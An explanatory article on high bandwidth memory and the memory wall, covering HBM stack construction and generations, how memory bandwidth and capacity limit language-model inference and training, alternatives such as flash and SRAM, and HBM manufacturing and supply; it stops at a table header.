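# High Bandwidth Memory, the Memory Wall and the Limits on AI Accelerators

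## The memory wall and how high bandwidth memory is built

High bandwidth memory (HBM) is computer memory made by stacking several memory chips and mounting the stack right beside a processor. The chips that train and run AI models in datacentres, mainly Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's TPUs, depend on it. Engineers developed HBM because the speed of processors' arithmetic was increasing much faster than the rate at which memory could supply data, a mismatch known as the memory wall. HBM addresses part of this mismatch by moving far more data per second than ordinary memory, but any single piece of data still takes about as long to arrive, and each processor has room for only a few stacks.

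### Latency, bandwidth and capacity

Most computers combine two kinds of memory. Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) stores each bit as electric charge on a tiny capacitor, with one transistor to reach it. This makes DRAM dense and cheap. The charge leaks, so the memory has to keep reading and rewriting its contents. This "refresh" can use 5 to 10 per cent of the potential data flow, according to *Highlights of the High-Bandwidth Memory (HBM) Standard*, a talk by the Nvidia researcher O'Connor (2014). Static random-access memory (SRAM) holds each bit in a small loop of transistors, usually six. It is fast, needs no refresh and can sit on the same die as the processor (a die is one piece of silicon cut from a wafer and carrying a circuit), but it takes far more area per bit.

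So designers use a little SRAM and a lot of DRAM. The SRAM serves mostly as a cache, which keeps copies of data the processor has used recently or is likely to use soon. When the data the processor needs isn't in the cache, called a miss, the processor has to fetch it from DRAM. Two AI chip companies, Cerebras and Groq, tried to do without DRAM by filling very large chips with SRAM. Language models soon became too large for the SRAM, and both companies had to add external DRAM (Ma and Patterson, 2026, *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*).

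Memory speed can refer to latency or bandwidth. Latency is the delay between a request and the arrival of the data, while bandwidth is the amount of data that arrives per second once it is flowing. Capacity is the amount the memory can hold. A rough comparison by Ma and Patterson shows that bandwidth can differ greatly without a similar difference in latency or capacity. A standard server memory module (DDR5) holds 64 gigabytes and delivers 51 gigabytes per second. A stack of HBM4, the newest generation, holds 48 gigabytes and delivers 1,638 gigabytes per second at a modest speed setting. Both have latencies between 10 and 100 nanoseconds.

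At those rates, reading the full contents of the DDR5 module takes about 1.25 seconds, and reading the full HBM stack takes about 0.03 seconds. But a program that has to fetch one item to learn where the next one is would gain almost nothing from HBM, because the stack is still made of DRAM cells and the traditional DRAM delays still apply, as O'Connor noted of the first standard. A processor can often hide latency by requesting data early or doing other work while it waits, but these techniques don't make up for a lack of bandwidth. The only remedies for that are a wider or faster connection, or a program that moves less data.

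### Wulf and McKee's argument

The phrase "memory wall" comes from a short note by two computer scientists at the University of Virginia, which appeared in *Computer Architecture News* in March 1995. Wulf and McKee (1994), in *Hitting the Memory Wall*, started from a textbook formula for the average time a processor needs to reach a piece of data:

t = p × t_cache + (1 − p) × t_DRAM

Here p is the share of accesses that the cache serves, and the other two terms on the right are the access times of the cache and of DRAM. They then assumed, in the cache's favour, that it would always keep pace with the processor, so that a cache access would always take one processor cycle. They also assumed that the cache would be perfect, missing only on data the program had never accessed before, which no cache of past data can hold. They put these first accesses at 1 per cent of the total and assumed that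 a DRAM access initially took four cycles. The average is then 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 4, or 1.03 cycles, only slightly more than a cache access takes.

"Hitting the Memory Wall" assumed that DRAM speeds up by 7 per cent a year and processors by 80 per cent, so the time a DRAM access takes, counted in processor cycles, multiplies by about 1.68 every year (1.80 ÷ 1.07). After ten years an access takes over 700 cycles, so even if only 1 per cent of memory accesses go to DRAM, they add about 7 cycles to the average. The paper projected an average access time of 1.52 cycles in 2000, 8.25 in 2005 and 98.8 in 2010.

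Wulf and McKee put the memory wall at an average access time of five cycles. At least one instruction in five refers to memory, so once the average access takes longer than five instructions, memory alone determines the speed and a faster processor doesn't finish the job any sooner. They wrote that this point was "less than a decade away", and their figures put it around 2004.

It did not happen on that schedule. Wulf and McKee partly expected this, since earlier predictions of an end to progress had all failed because of unstated assumptions. TU Wien's *The Memory Wall Fallacy*, a web page written in reply, argues that their main error was assuming a fixed miss rate. That seems right, because a program that goes over the same data many times accesses each item for the first time only once, so its miss rate can fall as it does more work on data it has already loaded. Processors also did not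 keep improving by 80 per cent a year.

Wulf and McKee's argument was about latency. They assumed that the processor was already using all of the memory's bandwidth and asked how long each access would take. An older warning, which McKee (2003) quoted in a set of slides, fits today's AI chips better. John Ousterhout wrote in 1989 that future computers were "likely to be limited in performance by memory bandwidth". AI programs mostly read large blocks of data in a predictable order, so their chips can request the data well ahead and hide much of the latency. The chips run short of bandwidth and of memory to hold the model. Ma and Patterson report that the rate of 64-bit arithmetic on Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. To avoid sitting idle, a GPU in 2022 therefore had to do nearly five times as much arithmetic on each byte it received as in 2012.

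### Inside a stack

HBM achieves high bandwidth by using many data wires. A first-generation stack has 1,024 of them, compared with a few dozen on an ordinary memory chip, and runs each one more slowly. Almost everything about how HBM is built follows from the need to fit those wires in.

The DRAM dies sit at the top of the stack. The first products had four, and current ones have up to sixteen. The first standard divided the stack into eight channels of 128 data wires each, with two channels per die in a four-die stack. Each channel has its own clock, commands and storage, so the processor can use all eight at once, and according to O'Connor, operations on one channel don't affect the others.

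Data leave each die downwards, passing through the dies below it in through-silicon vias (TSVs). An ordinary via connects two layers of wiring vertically within a chip, while a TSV goes right through the silicon and is joined to the die below by tiny solder balls called microbumps. According to Smith (2015), in *AMD Dives Deep On High Bandwidth Memory*, TSVs were the hardest of HBM's new techniques to master because they add the difficulties of stacking to the usual difficulties of making DRAM.

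The base die sits at the bottom of the stack. It operates the DRAM dies above it and handles traffic between the stack and the processor, but it holds no main storage.

The wires must then run sideways from the base die to the processor. With commands and addresses included, a 1,024-bit stack needs about 1,700 of them, and Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM4 Elevates AI Training Performance To New Heights* notes that a standard circuit board cannot carry nearly that many. The usual solution is an interposer, a slab of silicon that lies beneath both the stack and the processor. It has the fine metal wiring of a chip but no transistors. In 2015 Smith described interposers about 100 microns thick, which manufacturers could make on old equipment. That kept the cost down, but interposers were still expensive because they were larger than the processor.

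The processor sits next to the stack on the same interposer. Putting the memory on top of the processor would shorten the wires further, but a large GPU gives off too much heat for that to be practical.

This design saves a lot of energy. Whenever a wire switches between 0 and 1, a circuit has to charge or discharge it, which takes energy that grows with the length of the wire and roughly with the square of the voltage. Sending a bit across a few millimetres of interposer therefore takes much less energy than sending it across several centimetres of circuit board. Higher speeds also take more energy. A bit sent at 7 gigabits per second lasts one seventh as long as a bit sent at 1, and telling such short pulses apart requires precise clocks, strong signals and extra circuitry to correct distortion. Short, slow wires can do without most of this, but GDDR5, the graphics memory that HBM was meant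 to replace, used much of its power to distribute and maintain its fast clock, as Smith explained.

O'Connor put the energy at 6 to 7 picojoules per bit for HBM and 18 to 22 for GDDR5. AMD, the chip designer that built the first HBM products, measured 10.66 gigabytes per second per watt for GDDR5. *AMD's Next Generation GPU and High Bandwidth Memory Architecture* (Macri, 2015) gave 42.6 for HBM in a chart and "35+" in a footnote. AMD's numbers convert to about 12 picojoules per bit for GDDR5 and 3 to 4 for HBM. These are well below O'Connor's, so the absolute values evidently depend on what one counts. But the two rival companies both found HBM three to four times as efficient as GDDR5, and that ratio is probably sound.

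Because the wires must be short, each memory stack has to sit directly against the edge of the processor die, its "shoreline", where the circuits that drive the wires are. Electronic Design's *HBM4 and SPHBM4*, by an executive at the chip-interconnect company Eliyan, puts the limit at two stacks for every 25 millimetres of edge. Nvidia's B100 accelerator has eight stacks because it joins two processor dies, each with two stacks on each long side. Doubling a die's length and width quadruples the area for arithmetic but only doubles the edge available for memory. Tom's Hardware's *JEDEC releases new SPHBM4 standard to slash AI memory costs* notes that the wide connection also takes up considerable silicon inside the processor.

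### From Fiji to HBM4

The bandwidth of a stack follows from two numbers, the count of data pins and the rate of each pin in gigabits per second. Dividing by 8 turns bits into bytes:

bandwidth (GB/s) = pins × rate per pin (Gb/s) ÷ 8

For the first generation this gives 1,024 × 1 ÷ 8 = 128 gigabytes per second.

AMD began developing high bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2007 or 2008. In slides from August 2015, Macri, its technology chief for products, dated the start to seven years earlier, but the same slides show prototypes from 2007, and AMD's press release (AMD, 2015) counted eight years. AMD wanted to limit the power that memory used. It estimated that memory took 15 to 20 per cent of the 250 watts in its R9 290X graphics card, and that a faster successor to GDDR5 would have taken more. AMD and the Korean memory maker Hynix, now SK Hynix, announced their collaboration in 2011. JEDEC, the body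 in which chip companies agree on common standards, published the first HBM standard, *High Bandwidth Memory (HBM) DRAM*, in October 2013.

The first processors to use it were AMD's Fiji GPUs, which went on sale in 2015 in the Radeon R9 Fury cards. Each package contained 22 dies: the GPU, the interposer, and four stacks of four DRAM dies and a base die. Four stacks at 128 gigabytes per second make 512, against 320 for the R9 290X. (AMD's press release and one of Macri's slides print "512 Gb/s", gigabits, which is too low by a factor of eight.)

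Fiji had 50% more bandwidth than Nvidia's GeForce GTX Titan X, a card of the same period, but much less memory. Each of those early stacks held one gigabyte, giving Fiji four gigabytes in total, while the Titan X had twelve gigabytes of GDDR5. Smith had warned before the launch that four gigabytes could be a big problem for a new high-end card.

Later generations raised both figures. In the table below, each bandwidth comes from the formula, and each capacity is the largest number of dies multiplied by the highest capacity per die, with most of these values taken from Ma and Patterson. The year is that of the standard or, for HBM2E and HBM3E, of the makers' first announcements.

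| Generation | Year | Data pins | Rate per pin (Gb/s) | Bandwidth per stack (GB/s) | Largest stack (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM1 | 2013 | 1,024 | 1.0 | 128 | 4 |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 1,024 | 2.0 | 256 | 8 |
| HBM2, revised | 2018 | 1,024 | 2.4 | 307 | 24 |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 1,024 | 3.6 | 461 | 24 |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 1,024 | 6.4 | 819 | 24 |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,024 | 9.8 | 1,254 | 48 |
| HBM4 | 2025 | 2,048 | 8.0 | 2,048 | 64 |

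Published figures for HBM3E differ. Some tables pair a rate of 9.8 gigabits per second with a bandwidth of 1,229 gigabytes per second, but that is the bandwidth at 9.6, and 9.8 gives 1,254. Manufacturers have announced both speeds. The capacities in the table are maximums, some of which could increase. The table lists 24 gigabytes for HBM3, but JEDEC wrote that standard with room for a later 64-gigabyte stack of sixteen dies.

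The bandwidth of a stack grew 16-fold from HBM1 to HBM4. Doubling the number of pins contributed a factor of two, and running each pin faster contributed the other factor of eight. HBM was "wide and slow" in 2015, but an HBM4 pin at its standard rate is faster than the 7-gigabit-per-second GDDR5 pins whose power consumption prompted HBM's development. Lower voltages have helped limit energy use; HBM3, for instance, signals to the processor with a swing of 0.4 volts.

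### HBM4 and SPHBM4

JEDEC published HBM4 in April 2025. The standard doubles the data pins per stack to 2,048 and the channels from 16 to 32. Each pin transfers up to 8 gigabits per second, which is slower than the fastest HBM3E. The maximum bandwidth per stack is 2,048 × 8 ÷ 8 = 2,048 gigabytes per second. A stack can have 4, 8, 12 or 16 DRAM dies of 3 or 4 gigabytes each.

On paper this returns to the original idea of more wires running at lower speeds, but the manufacturers then raised the speeds again. Samsung (2026) announced in February that it was shipping HBM4 at 11.7 gigabits per second per pin, or about 3,000 gigabytes per second for each stack, and that the part could reach 13, or about 3,300. Micron, the American maker, runs its pins at over 11 gigabits per second, according to Evertiq's *Micron begins volume shipment of HBM4 36GB 12H* (2026), and Micron (2026) gives the bandwidth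 as more than 2.8 terabytes per second. Tom's Hardware reported that SK Hynix certified its version at 10, or 2,560 gigabytes per second. These are the makers' own figures, but they mean that stacks sold as HBM4 differ in bandwidth by almost half, and that the standard's 2,048 gigabytes per second is now closer to a minimum than a maximum.

Capacity has grown less. The HBM4 stacks that Samsung and Micron put into volume production in early 2026 have twelve dies and hold at most 36 gigabytes. Micron had also sent samples of a 48-gigabyte stack with sixteen dies. The standard allows up to 64 gigabytes, which requires sixteen of the larger 4-gigabyte dies.

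Memory makers are also changing how they make the base die. In earlier generations they usually used the same process as for the DRAM, which suits capacitors but is poor at fast logic. For HBM4, most are moving to the processes that processor makers use. Samsung builds its base die in a 4-nanometre logic process, and SK Hynix uses a 12-nanometre die from the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC, according to Korean press reports summarised by DIGITIMES Asia. A base die made this way can drive 2,048 fast pins more efficiently. It can also include circuits that a particular customer wants, and Samsung plans to ship samples of such custom HBM in 2027.

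In July 2026 JEDEC released a variant with a narrower connection. Standard Package High Bandwidth Memory (SPHBM4) keeps the DRAM dies of HBM4 but puts a different base die under them. According to JEDEC, the new base die combines the 2,048 data signals into 512, each running four times as fast. At 32 gigabits per second per signal, the bandwidth is unchanged at 512 × 32 ÷ 8 = 2,048 gigabytes per second. The fastest grade in the standard, 46 gigabits per second, would reach 2,944 gigabytes per second. With a quarter of the data wires, the contacts can be further apart, so the stack can sit on an ordinary organic substrate, the resin-based board on which chip packages normally rest, without a silicon interposer.

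The wires can also be longer, up to 20 millimetres, which loosens the shoreline limit. Electronic Design estimates that three stacks would fit along 25 millimetres of edge, where HBM4 fits two, giving about 50 per cent more bandwidth and capacity around the same processor. An interconnect company has an interest in that comparison, but the reasoning behind it is simple.

SPHBM4's drawbacks are the ones HBM was designed to avoid. Fast signals need equalisation, error correction and careful timing, and the extra circuitry adds a few nanoseconds of latency. Analysts disagree about power consumption. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) lists higher consumption as a drawback, while Tom's Hardware says the effect can't be known until manufacturers publish real designs, because using a quarter as many drivers might offset the higher speed. The history of GDDR5 supports TrendForce's view. SPHBM4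 uses as much DRAM per stack as HBM4, so it can save on packaging but does not help with the supply of memory dies. As of July 2026, TrendForce considered the timeline for products unclear.

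## How memory limits the training and running of AI models

How much HBM's bandwidth helps depends on how much arithmetic a program does with each byte it receives. That ratio is the program's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations per byte read from or written to memory. The roofline model, a standard rule in computer architecture, turns it into an upper limit on speed:

attainable speed = the lesser of (peak arithmetic) and (bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

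A chip that can do 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, with memory that delivers 8 terabytes per second, can do about 281 operations for each byte delivered. Programs that do fewer operations per byte are memory-bound, so extra arithmetic units would sit idle, while programs that do more are compute-bound and would not run faster with faster memory. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) applies this rule across the field and concludes that memory is the decisive constraint. This conclusion is truer of some parts of a model's work than of others.

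### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

A language model consists mostly of large matrices of learned numbers, called weights or parameters. It reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the chip does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. A 16-bit weight occupies two bytes, so a chip that handles one token at a time does about one operation per byte it reads from memory. If it handles 100 tokens together, it reads each weight once and uses it 100 times, which raises the figure to about 100 operations per byte.

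In prefill, the first phase of running a model, the chip processes the whole prompt at once. A prompt of 8,192 tokens gives an intensity of about 8,192 on the weights, far above 281, so prefill is usually compute-bound. In decode, the second phase, the model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the one before. For a single user, the chip must read all the weights again for every token, so the intensity is about one.

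*AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) compared two models on an Intel server processor: GPT-2, which writes token by token, and BERT-Base, which processes all its tokens at once. The two models have largely the same configuration and need a similar number of operations, but GPT-2 took much longer because it moved far more data.

Decode also involves a second stream of data. In a model's attention layers, each new token draws on all the earlier ones through two sets of stored numbers per token, called keys and values. Software keeps these in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them, and the chip rereads the cache for each new token. The cache takes up this many bytes per token:

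2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

For Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, this gives 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or 0.33 megabytes. All users of a model share its weights, but each has a separate cache. Serving more users together therefore raises the intensity of the work on the weights but not of attention, which Patel and Singh describe as memory-bound at any batch size.

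### One model on two chips

A dense 70-billion-parameter model, which uses every weight for every token, takes up 140 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers. Suppose it runs on the chip above with 192 gigabytes of HBM, roughly the specification of Nvidia's B200. Reading the weights takes 17.5 milliseconds for each token, so one user gets at most 57 tokens per second. The arithmetic for each token takes only 0.06 milliseconds.

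Batching keeps the arithmetic units busier by writing one token for each of many users every time the chip reads the weights. Counting only the weights, a batch of about 281 users would occupy the units fully. But with 8,192 tokens of text each, every user needs 2.7 gigabytes of cache, and the weights leave only 52 gigabytes free, enough for 19 users. Each step then reads about 191 gigabytes, which takes 24 milliseconds. The arithmetic on the weights takes 1.2 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are busy about 5 per cent of the time.

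Nvidia's Rubin GPU, which uses HBM4, performs better. Nvidia lists it with 288 gigabytes of memory, 19.2 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, and 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers or 17.5 × 10¹⁵ on 8-bit numbers. The last column below assumes that weights and cache are stored in 8 bits.

| | B200-class chip, 16-bit | Rubin, 16-bit | Rubin, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most tokens per second for one user | 57 | 137 | 274 |
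| Batch that would fill the arithmetic units (weights alone) | 281 | 208 | 456 |
| Users that fit, at 8,192 tokens each | 19 | 55 | 162 |
| Tokens per second for all those users | 800 | 3,700 | 10,800 |
| Share of time arithmetic units are busy | 5% | 13% | 9% |

These figures are upper limits, because no real chip reaches its full bandwidth. They also exclude the arithmetic for attention, which would add about 15 per cent at this length.

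More memory capacity would allow larger batches, but it couldn't keep the arithmetic units fully busy. On Rubin, in 16-bit numbers, reading one user's cache takes 0.14 milliseconds, and the arithmetic on the weights for that user's next token takes 0.035 milliseconds. Each extra user adds both times, so even with unlimited capacity the arithmetic units would be busy at most a quarter of the time. The batch of 208 in the table would keep them fully busy only if the caches were negligible. Once each user has more than about 2,000 tokens, reading the cache takes longer than the arithmetic.

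Smaller models run into the capacity limit too. In *FlashAccel*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) give the example of Qwen3-32B on an 80-gigabyte Nvidia H100. The weights take up 64 gigabytes and 8,000 tokens of context for each user take up about two more, so the GPU has room for at most eight users at a time.

Changes in the memory specification therefore affect how fast a model can respond and how many users it can serve. Nvidia announced Rubin with a memory bandwidth of 22 terabytes per second and later lowered the figure (Amir, 2026, *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*; PCWPlus, *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*). Peak arithmetic stayed the same, but the one-user ceiling in the example fell from 157 tokens per second to 137. Memory capacity may also be reduced. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing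 lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*, designs for Rubin's successor go as low as 192 gigabytes because of the memory shortage. A Rubin with 192 gigabytes would fit 19 users instead of 55.

### Training

Training resembles prefill more than decode. In each step, the chips run a batch of existing text, often millions of tokens, through the model and compute a gradient for each weight, which gives the direction to adjust it. Because all the text is available in advance, a chip can process thousands of tokens together and reuse each weight it reads. Most of the work is large matrix multiplications, which are compute-bound.

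Some steps remain memory-bound. Normalising a layer's output, or adding two layers' outputs together, takes only a few operations per number. So does the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights. Adam, a common optimiser, moves about 28 bytes per parameter in each update and does perhaps a dozen operations on them. For a 70-billion-parameter model that comes to 2 terabytes, which one Rubin GPU can move in a tenth of a second. The update adds little to training time despite its very low arithmetic intensity, because the matrix arithmetic for a batch of 4 million tokens would take the same GPU seven minutes at peak speed, at the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

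Memory capacity matters much more. A common training method uses 16 bytes per parameter: two for the weight, two for its gradient and twelve for the optimiser, which stores a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages. Our 70-billion-parameter model then needs 1,120 gigabytes, which takes at least four Rubin GPUs to hold. A trillion-parameter model needs 16 terabytes, most of the 20.7 terabytes in a rack of 72 GPUs. Activations, the intermediate results used to compute the gradients, need additional memory.

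Gholami and colleagues describe two ways to reduce the memory needed for training. Microsoft's ZeRO framework splits the optimiser's data among the chips so that they don't all hold the same copy, which allowed models eight times larger to fit in the same memory. Recomputation discards many of the activations and calculates them again when needed, which can cut the memory they use up to fivefold but requires 20 per cent more arithmetic. The drawback of splitting a model is that the chips have to exchange data over links that are much slower than HBM.

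### Is the gap still growing?

Gholami and colleagues found that, every two years over a 20-year period, the peak arithmetic speed of server hardware grew 3-fold, DRAM bandwidth 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4-fold. Over the full 20 years, those rates compound to about 60,000-fold, 100-fold and 30-fold. Ma and Patterson's figures for Nvidia's GPUs from 2012 to 2022 show the same pattern, and they expect the gap to keep growing.

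Whether the gap between arithmetic and memory bandwidth is still widening now depends on the number format. Ma and Patterson counted 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific computing but little for language models; Rubin's 64-bit rate is less than 1 per cent of its 16-bit rate. In 16-bit numbers, the gap narrowed between the two chips in the example, since arithmetic grew 1.8-fold and bandwidth 2.4-fold. But Rubin does 8-bit arithmetic 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit, while halving the size of each number only doubles how many the memory can deliver. As the table shows, switching to 8 bits nearly triples the output but leaves the arithmetic units idle for more of the time.

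### Software savings and growing demand

Smaller number formats are still the most widely used software remedy, because they save both memory capacity and bandwidth. Patel and Singh report that one method, GPTQ, compresses weights to three or four bits with minimal loss of accuracy. Activations are harder to compress. In models above roughly 6.7 billion parameters, a few activations are around a hundred times larger than the rest, and a scale coarse enough to cover those few loses the detail in the others.

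Designers have also made the KV cache smaller. In the original design every attention head had its own keys and values. Grouped-query attention, which Llama 3 uses, lets several heads share one set. Multi-head latent attention, from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, stores a compressed version about a tenth the size of the original design's cache.

Speculative decoding uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle while the accelerator reads weights from memory. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, reading its weights once. If the small model drafts four tokens and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of acceptance, a pass yields 3.4 tokens on average instead of one. The gain shrinks with large batches, which leave less arithmetic capacity idle.

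When a model still doesn't fit, software can leave part of it in the host computer's ordinary memory. In *DAK*, Lin, Guo and Lin (2026) had the GPU read that part directly instead of first copying it into HBM, and achieved up to three times the speed of earlier systems. On the Nvidia GH200 they used, adding host memory raises capacity by 500 per cent but total bandwidth by only 12.5 per cent.

Mixture-of-experts models divide their feed-forward layers, which hold most of the weights, into many "experts" and send each token to only a few. Mixtral 8×7B has 46.7 billion parameters but uses only 12.9 billion per token. For one user this saves bandwidth, since the chip reads 26 gigabytes per token instead of 93. But all the experts have to stay in memory, and with many users the chip reads nearly all of them while each one serves only some of the tokens. By the roofline rule, Mixtral needs a batch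 of about 1,000 to use the B200-class chip's full computing capacity, compared with 281 for a dense model. The blog post *Nvidia Inference* (2026) also notes that mixture-of-experts models lower utilisation.

Long contexts can cancel out the savings from using less cache per token. At 4,096 tokens, GPT-3's cache takes 19.3 gigabytes by Patel and Singh's figures. Llama 3 70B needs one fourteenth as much per token, but its cache takes 42.9 gigabytes at 128,000 tokens, and a single Rubin GPU has room for three users with contexts that long. Reasoning models add to the context by writing long chains of intermediate "thoughts" before they answer, and they generate this text during decode, the memory-bound phase.

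Memory is the main limit on decode, but not on prefill or most of training. Reasoning is making decode a larger share of the work. Ma and Patterson list the delay of messages between chips alongside memory as a limit on decode, because a large model has to be split across many chips that exchange small messages for every token.

### Flash, computing near memory, and SRAM

The alternatives to HBM make very different trade-offs between capacity and speed. The table uses Ma and Patterson's estimates for the two stacks and Nvidia's specification for the Groq 3, a chip that relies on SRAM.

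| Memory | Capacity (GB) | Read bandwidth (GB/s) | Time to read it all |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4 stack | 48 | 1,638 | 29 ms |
| High bandwidth flash stack (projected) | 512 | 1,638 | 313 ms |
| SRAM on one Groq 3 chip | 0.5 | 150,000 | 0.003 ms |

High bandwidth flash (HBF), which the storage company SanDisk proposed, replaces the DRAM in an HBM stack with flash, the memory used in solid-state drives. The last column of the table shows its main limitation. A model that had to read a full flash stack for every token could generate only about three tokens per second. HBF therefore suits data that the chip must have on hand but doesn't read at every step, such as rarely used experts.

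*Exploring High-Bandwidth Flash for Modern LLM Inference* (Son, Park and colleagues, 2026) simulated systems of eight GPUs that had to produce a token for every user within a tenth of a second. Replacing most or all of the HBM with flash allowed batches 1.3 to 5.3 times larger. But in simulations at the speed of existing low-latency flash, about 0.35 terabytes per second per stack, the batches were often smaller than with HBM4.

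Latency is another problem, because the amount of data in transit has to equal bandwidth times latency. At 2 terabytes per second, flash with a latency of 20 microseconds needs 40 megabytes in transit, while HBM, at about one microsecond, needs 2. In *SlipStream*, Saxena, Taneja and colleagues (2026) found in simulation that today's GPU designs can't keep enough requests open for flash, so models run up to 12.8 times slower than they would if flash had HBM's latency. They recovered 92 per cent of the ideal speed by fetching weights early, in the exact order the program would use them.

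Flash also wears out as it is rewritten, and researchers disagree about how much this matters. Son and colleagues found that storing the KV cache in flash would exceed its typical life of 100,000 write cycles within three years in most cases. Wang and colleagues think flash can last. They estimated that a one-terabyte device could take 55 terabytes of writes a day for five years, and compared this with DeepSeek's traffic figures, which come to 23 to 27 terabytes of cache written per GPU per day. Cache size explains at least part of the disagreement. DeepSeek's numbers imply about 65 kilobytes per token, a fifth of what Llama 3 70B needs. At Llama's size, 23 terabytes a day would rise to about 114, more than the device could take. Keeping only the weights in flash, as Saxena and colleagues propose, avoids the problem.

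Another approach moves some of the arithmetic to the memory. Ma and Patterson distinguish processing *in* memory, with small processors on the DRAM die itself, from processing *near* memory, with the processors on a separate die close by. They put bandwidth per watt at 5 to 10 times the standard for processing in memory and 2 to 5 times for processing near memory. They still prefer processing near memory for datacentres, because it can work with pieces of a model as large as 16 to 32 gigabytes, while processing in memory requires software to cut the model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes that rarely interact. One near-memory design would put processors in the base die of an HBM stack, keeping HBM's bandwidth and cutting power two- to threefold, though heat limits how much arithmetic fits there. Patel and Singh call processing in memory the most promising near-term response to the memory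 wall. The disagreement may be partly about terminology, since Ma and Patterson complain that other papers use "processing in memory" for both designs.

SRAM has changed the most since Ma and Patterson wrote. They judged SRAM alone "insufficient" for language models because Groq and Cerebras had both had to add DRAM. Their judgment is still correct about capacity. A rack of 256 Groq 3 chips holds 128 gigabytes of SRAM, too little for the 140-gigabyte model in the example. The rack also includes 12 terabytes of DDR5.

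But Nvidia now pairs these racks with Rubin GPUs and splits each layer of the model between them. According to Nvidia, the GPUs keep the KV cache in HBM and compute attention, while the Groq chips compute the feed-forward part, and the two exchange intermediate results for every token. This puts the KV cache, which grows with each user, in the larger memory and the fixed feed-forward weights in the faster one. The Groq chips can also draft tokens for speculative decoding.

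In August 2026 Nvidia announced that the Groq 3 racks were in full production. Nvidia reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had measured a median of 3,431 tokens per second on Gemma 4 31B with 100,000 tokens of context. A single Rubin GPU that had to read 31 billion 8-bit weights for each token could not exceed about 620 tokens per second.

Cerebras, which makes chips the size of a whole silicon wafer, has gone further with SRAM. It serves OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second, according to a company post, *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026). *Cerebras Deploys Trillion-Parameter AI Models* (SnipVote, 2026), an AI-written digest of another company post, describes a 3-trillion-parameter model whose weights stay on the chips, spread over 59 wafers with 44 gigabytes of SRAM each. If that is right, SRAM can hold even a very large model, and the objection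 becomes the cost of using so many wafers.

Cerebras, too, now combines its chips with GPUs. In November 2026 it put into production a system that uses AMD GPUs for prefill and its own wafers for decode. Cerebras says the system produces five times as many tokens per megawatt at the same speed (Talpade, 2026, *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference*). Cerebras and Nvidia have also announced a multiyear collaboration to divide the work between their chips.

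## Who makes high bandwidth memory and why it is short

SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM. They also make more than 90 per cent of all DRAM, according to *AI Has a Memory Problem*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. HBM and ordinary DRAM start on the same production lines, so a factory that makes more of one makes less of the other, and both were in short supply in 2026.

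### From wafer to accelerator

Production begins as it does for any DRAM. Machines build transistors, capacitors and wiring on a silicon wafer 300 millimetres across, which holds hundreds of dies. For HBM, they also etch deep, narrow holes partway through the silicon of each die and fill them with copper to make the TSVs. The maker then glues the wafer to a carrier and grinds down the back of the wafer until the copper shows. This leaves each die a few tens of microns thick, thinner than most human hairs.

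One bad die can ruin a whole stack, so the maker tests the dies first and stacks only those that pass. It then has to join each die to the next through thousands of microbumps.

SK Hynix does this with a method called mass reflow moulded underfill. It stacks the dies, heats them until the solder in all the layers melts at the same time, and then forces liquid resin into the gaps. Samsung and Micron have used thermal compression with a non-conductive film. They put a thin film between the dies, and a machine presses and heats each die in turn until its bumps push through the film and join. SK Hynix's method is faster, because many stacks can go through the oven together, and its resin conducts heat well. But very thin dies tend to warp when nothing presses on them. The film method keeps them flat, though it takes more time per layer and risks leaving trapped gaps.

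Small losses compound quickly in either method. If each bond in a 12-layer stack succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the chance that all twelve succeed is 0.99¹², or about 89 per cent. Each failed stack wastes twelve dies that had already passed their tests. At 98 per cent per bond, only 78 per cent of stacks survive. With sixteen layers at 99 per cent per bond, 85 per cent do. These numbers are only illustrative, because real stacks have some spare TSVs to work around faults and failures are not independent.

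The maker tests each finished stack at full speed, but the customer also has to approve the product before the maker can sell it in volume. Nvidia, for example, mounts samples beside its own processor and checks their speed, heat and errors. If the samples fail, the maker may have to change the design and start again with new wafers, which takes months.

In the final step, packaging, a company such as TSMC mounts the stacks and the processor on an interposer. If each of eight stacks had a 99 per cent chance of attaching properly, about 92 per cent of packages would work. Failures at this stage are the most expensive, since they can waste a processor and all eight stacks.

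### The wafer trade-off

A gigabyte of HBM takes much more silicon than a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. The TSVs and the circuits for its many data wires take up room on each die, and stacking wastes some dies. Micron says the wafers used for one gigabyte of HBM could have made about three gigabytes of ordinary DRAM. The Korean brokerage Meritz Securities puts the figure at three or four gigabytes, according to *2028년 HBM 벌써 동났다?* (박, 2026).

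*Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026), from the market-research firm TrendForce, allows a check on both. It estimated HBM's share of the three makers' DRAM wafers and its share of all DRAM bits. The last column below divides the wafers used per bit of HBM by the wafers used per bit of other DRAM.

| End of year | HBM's share of wafers | HBM's share of bits | Implied trade |
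|---|---|---|---|
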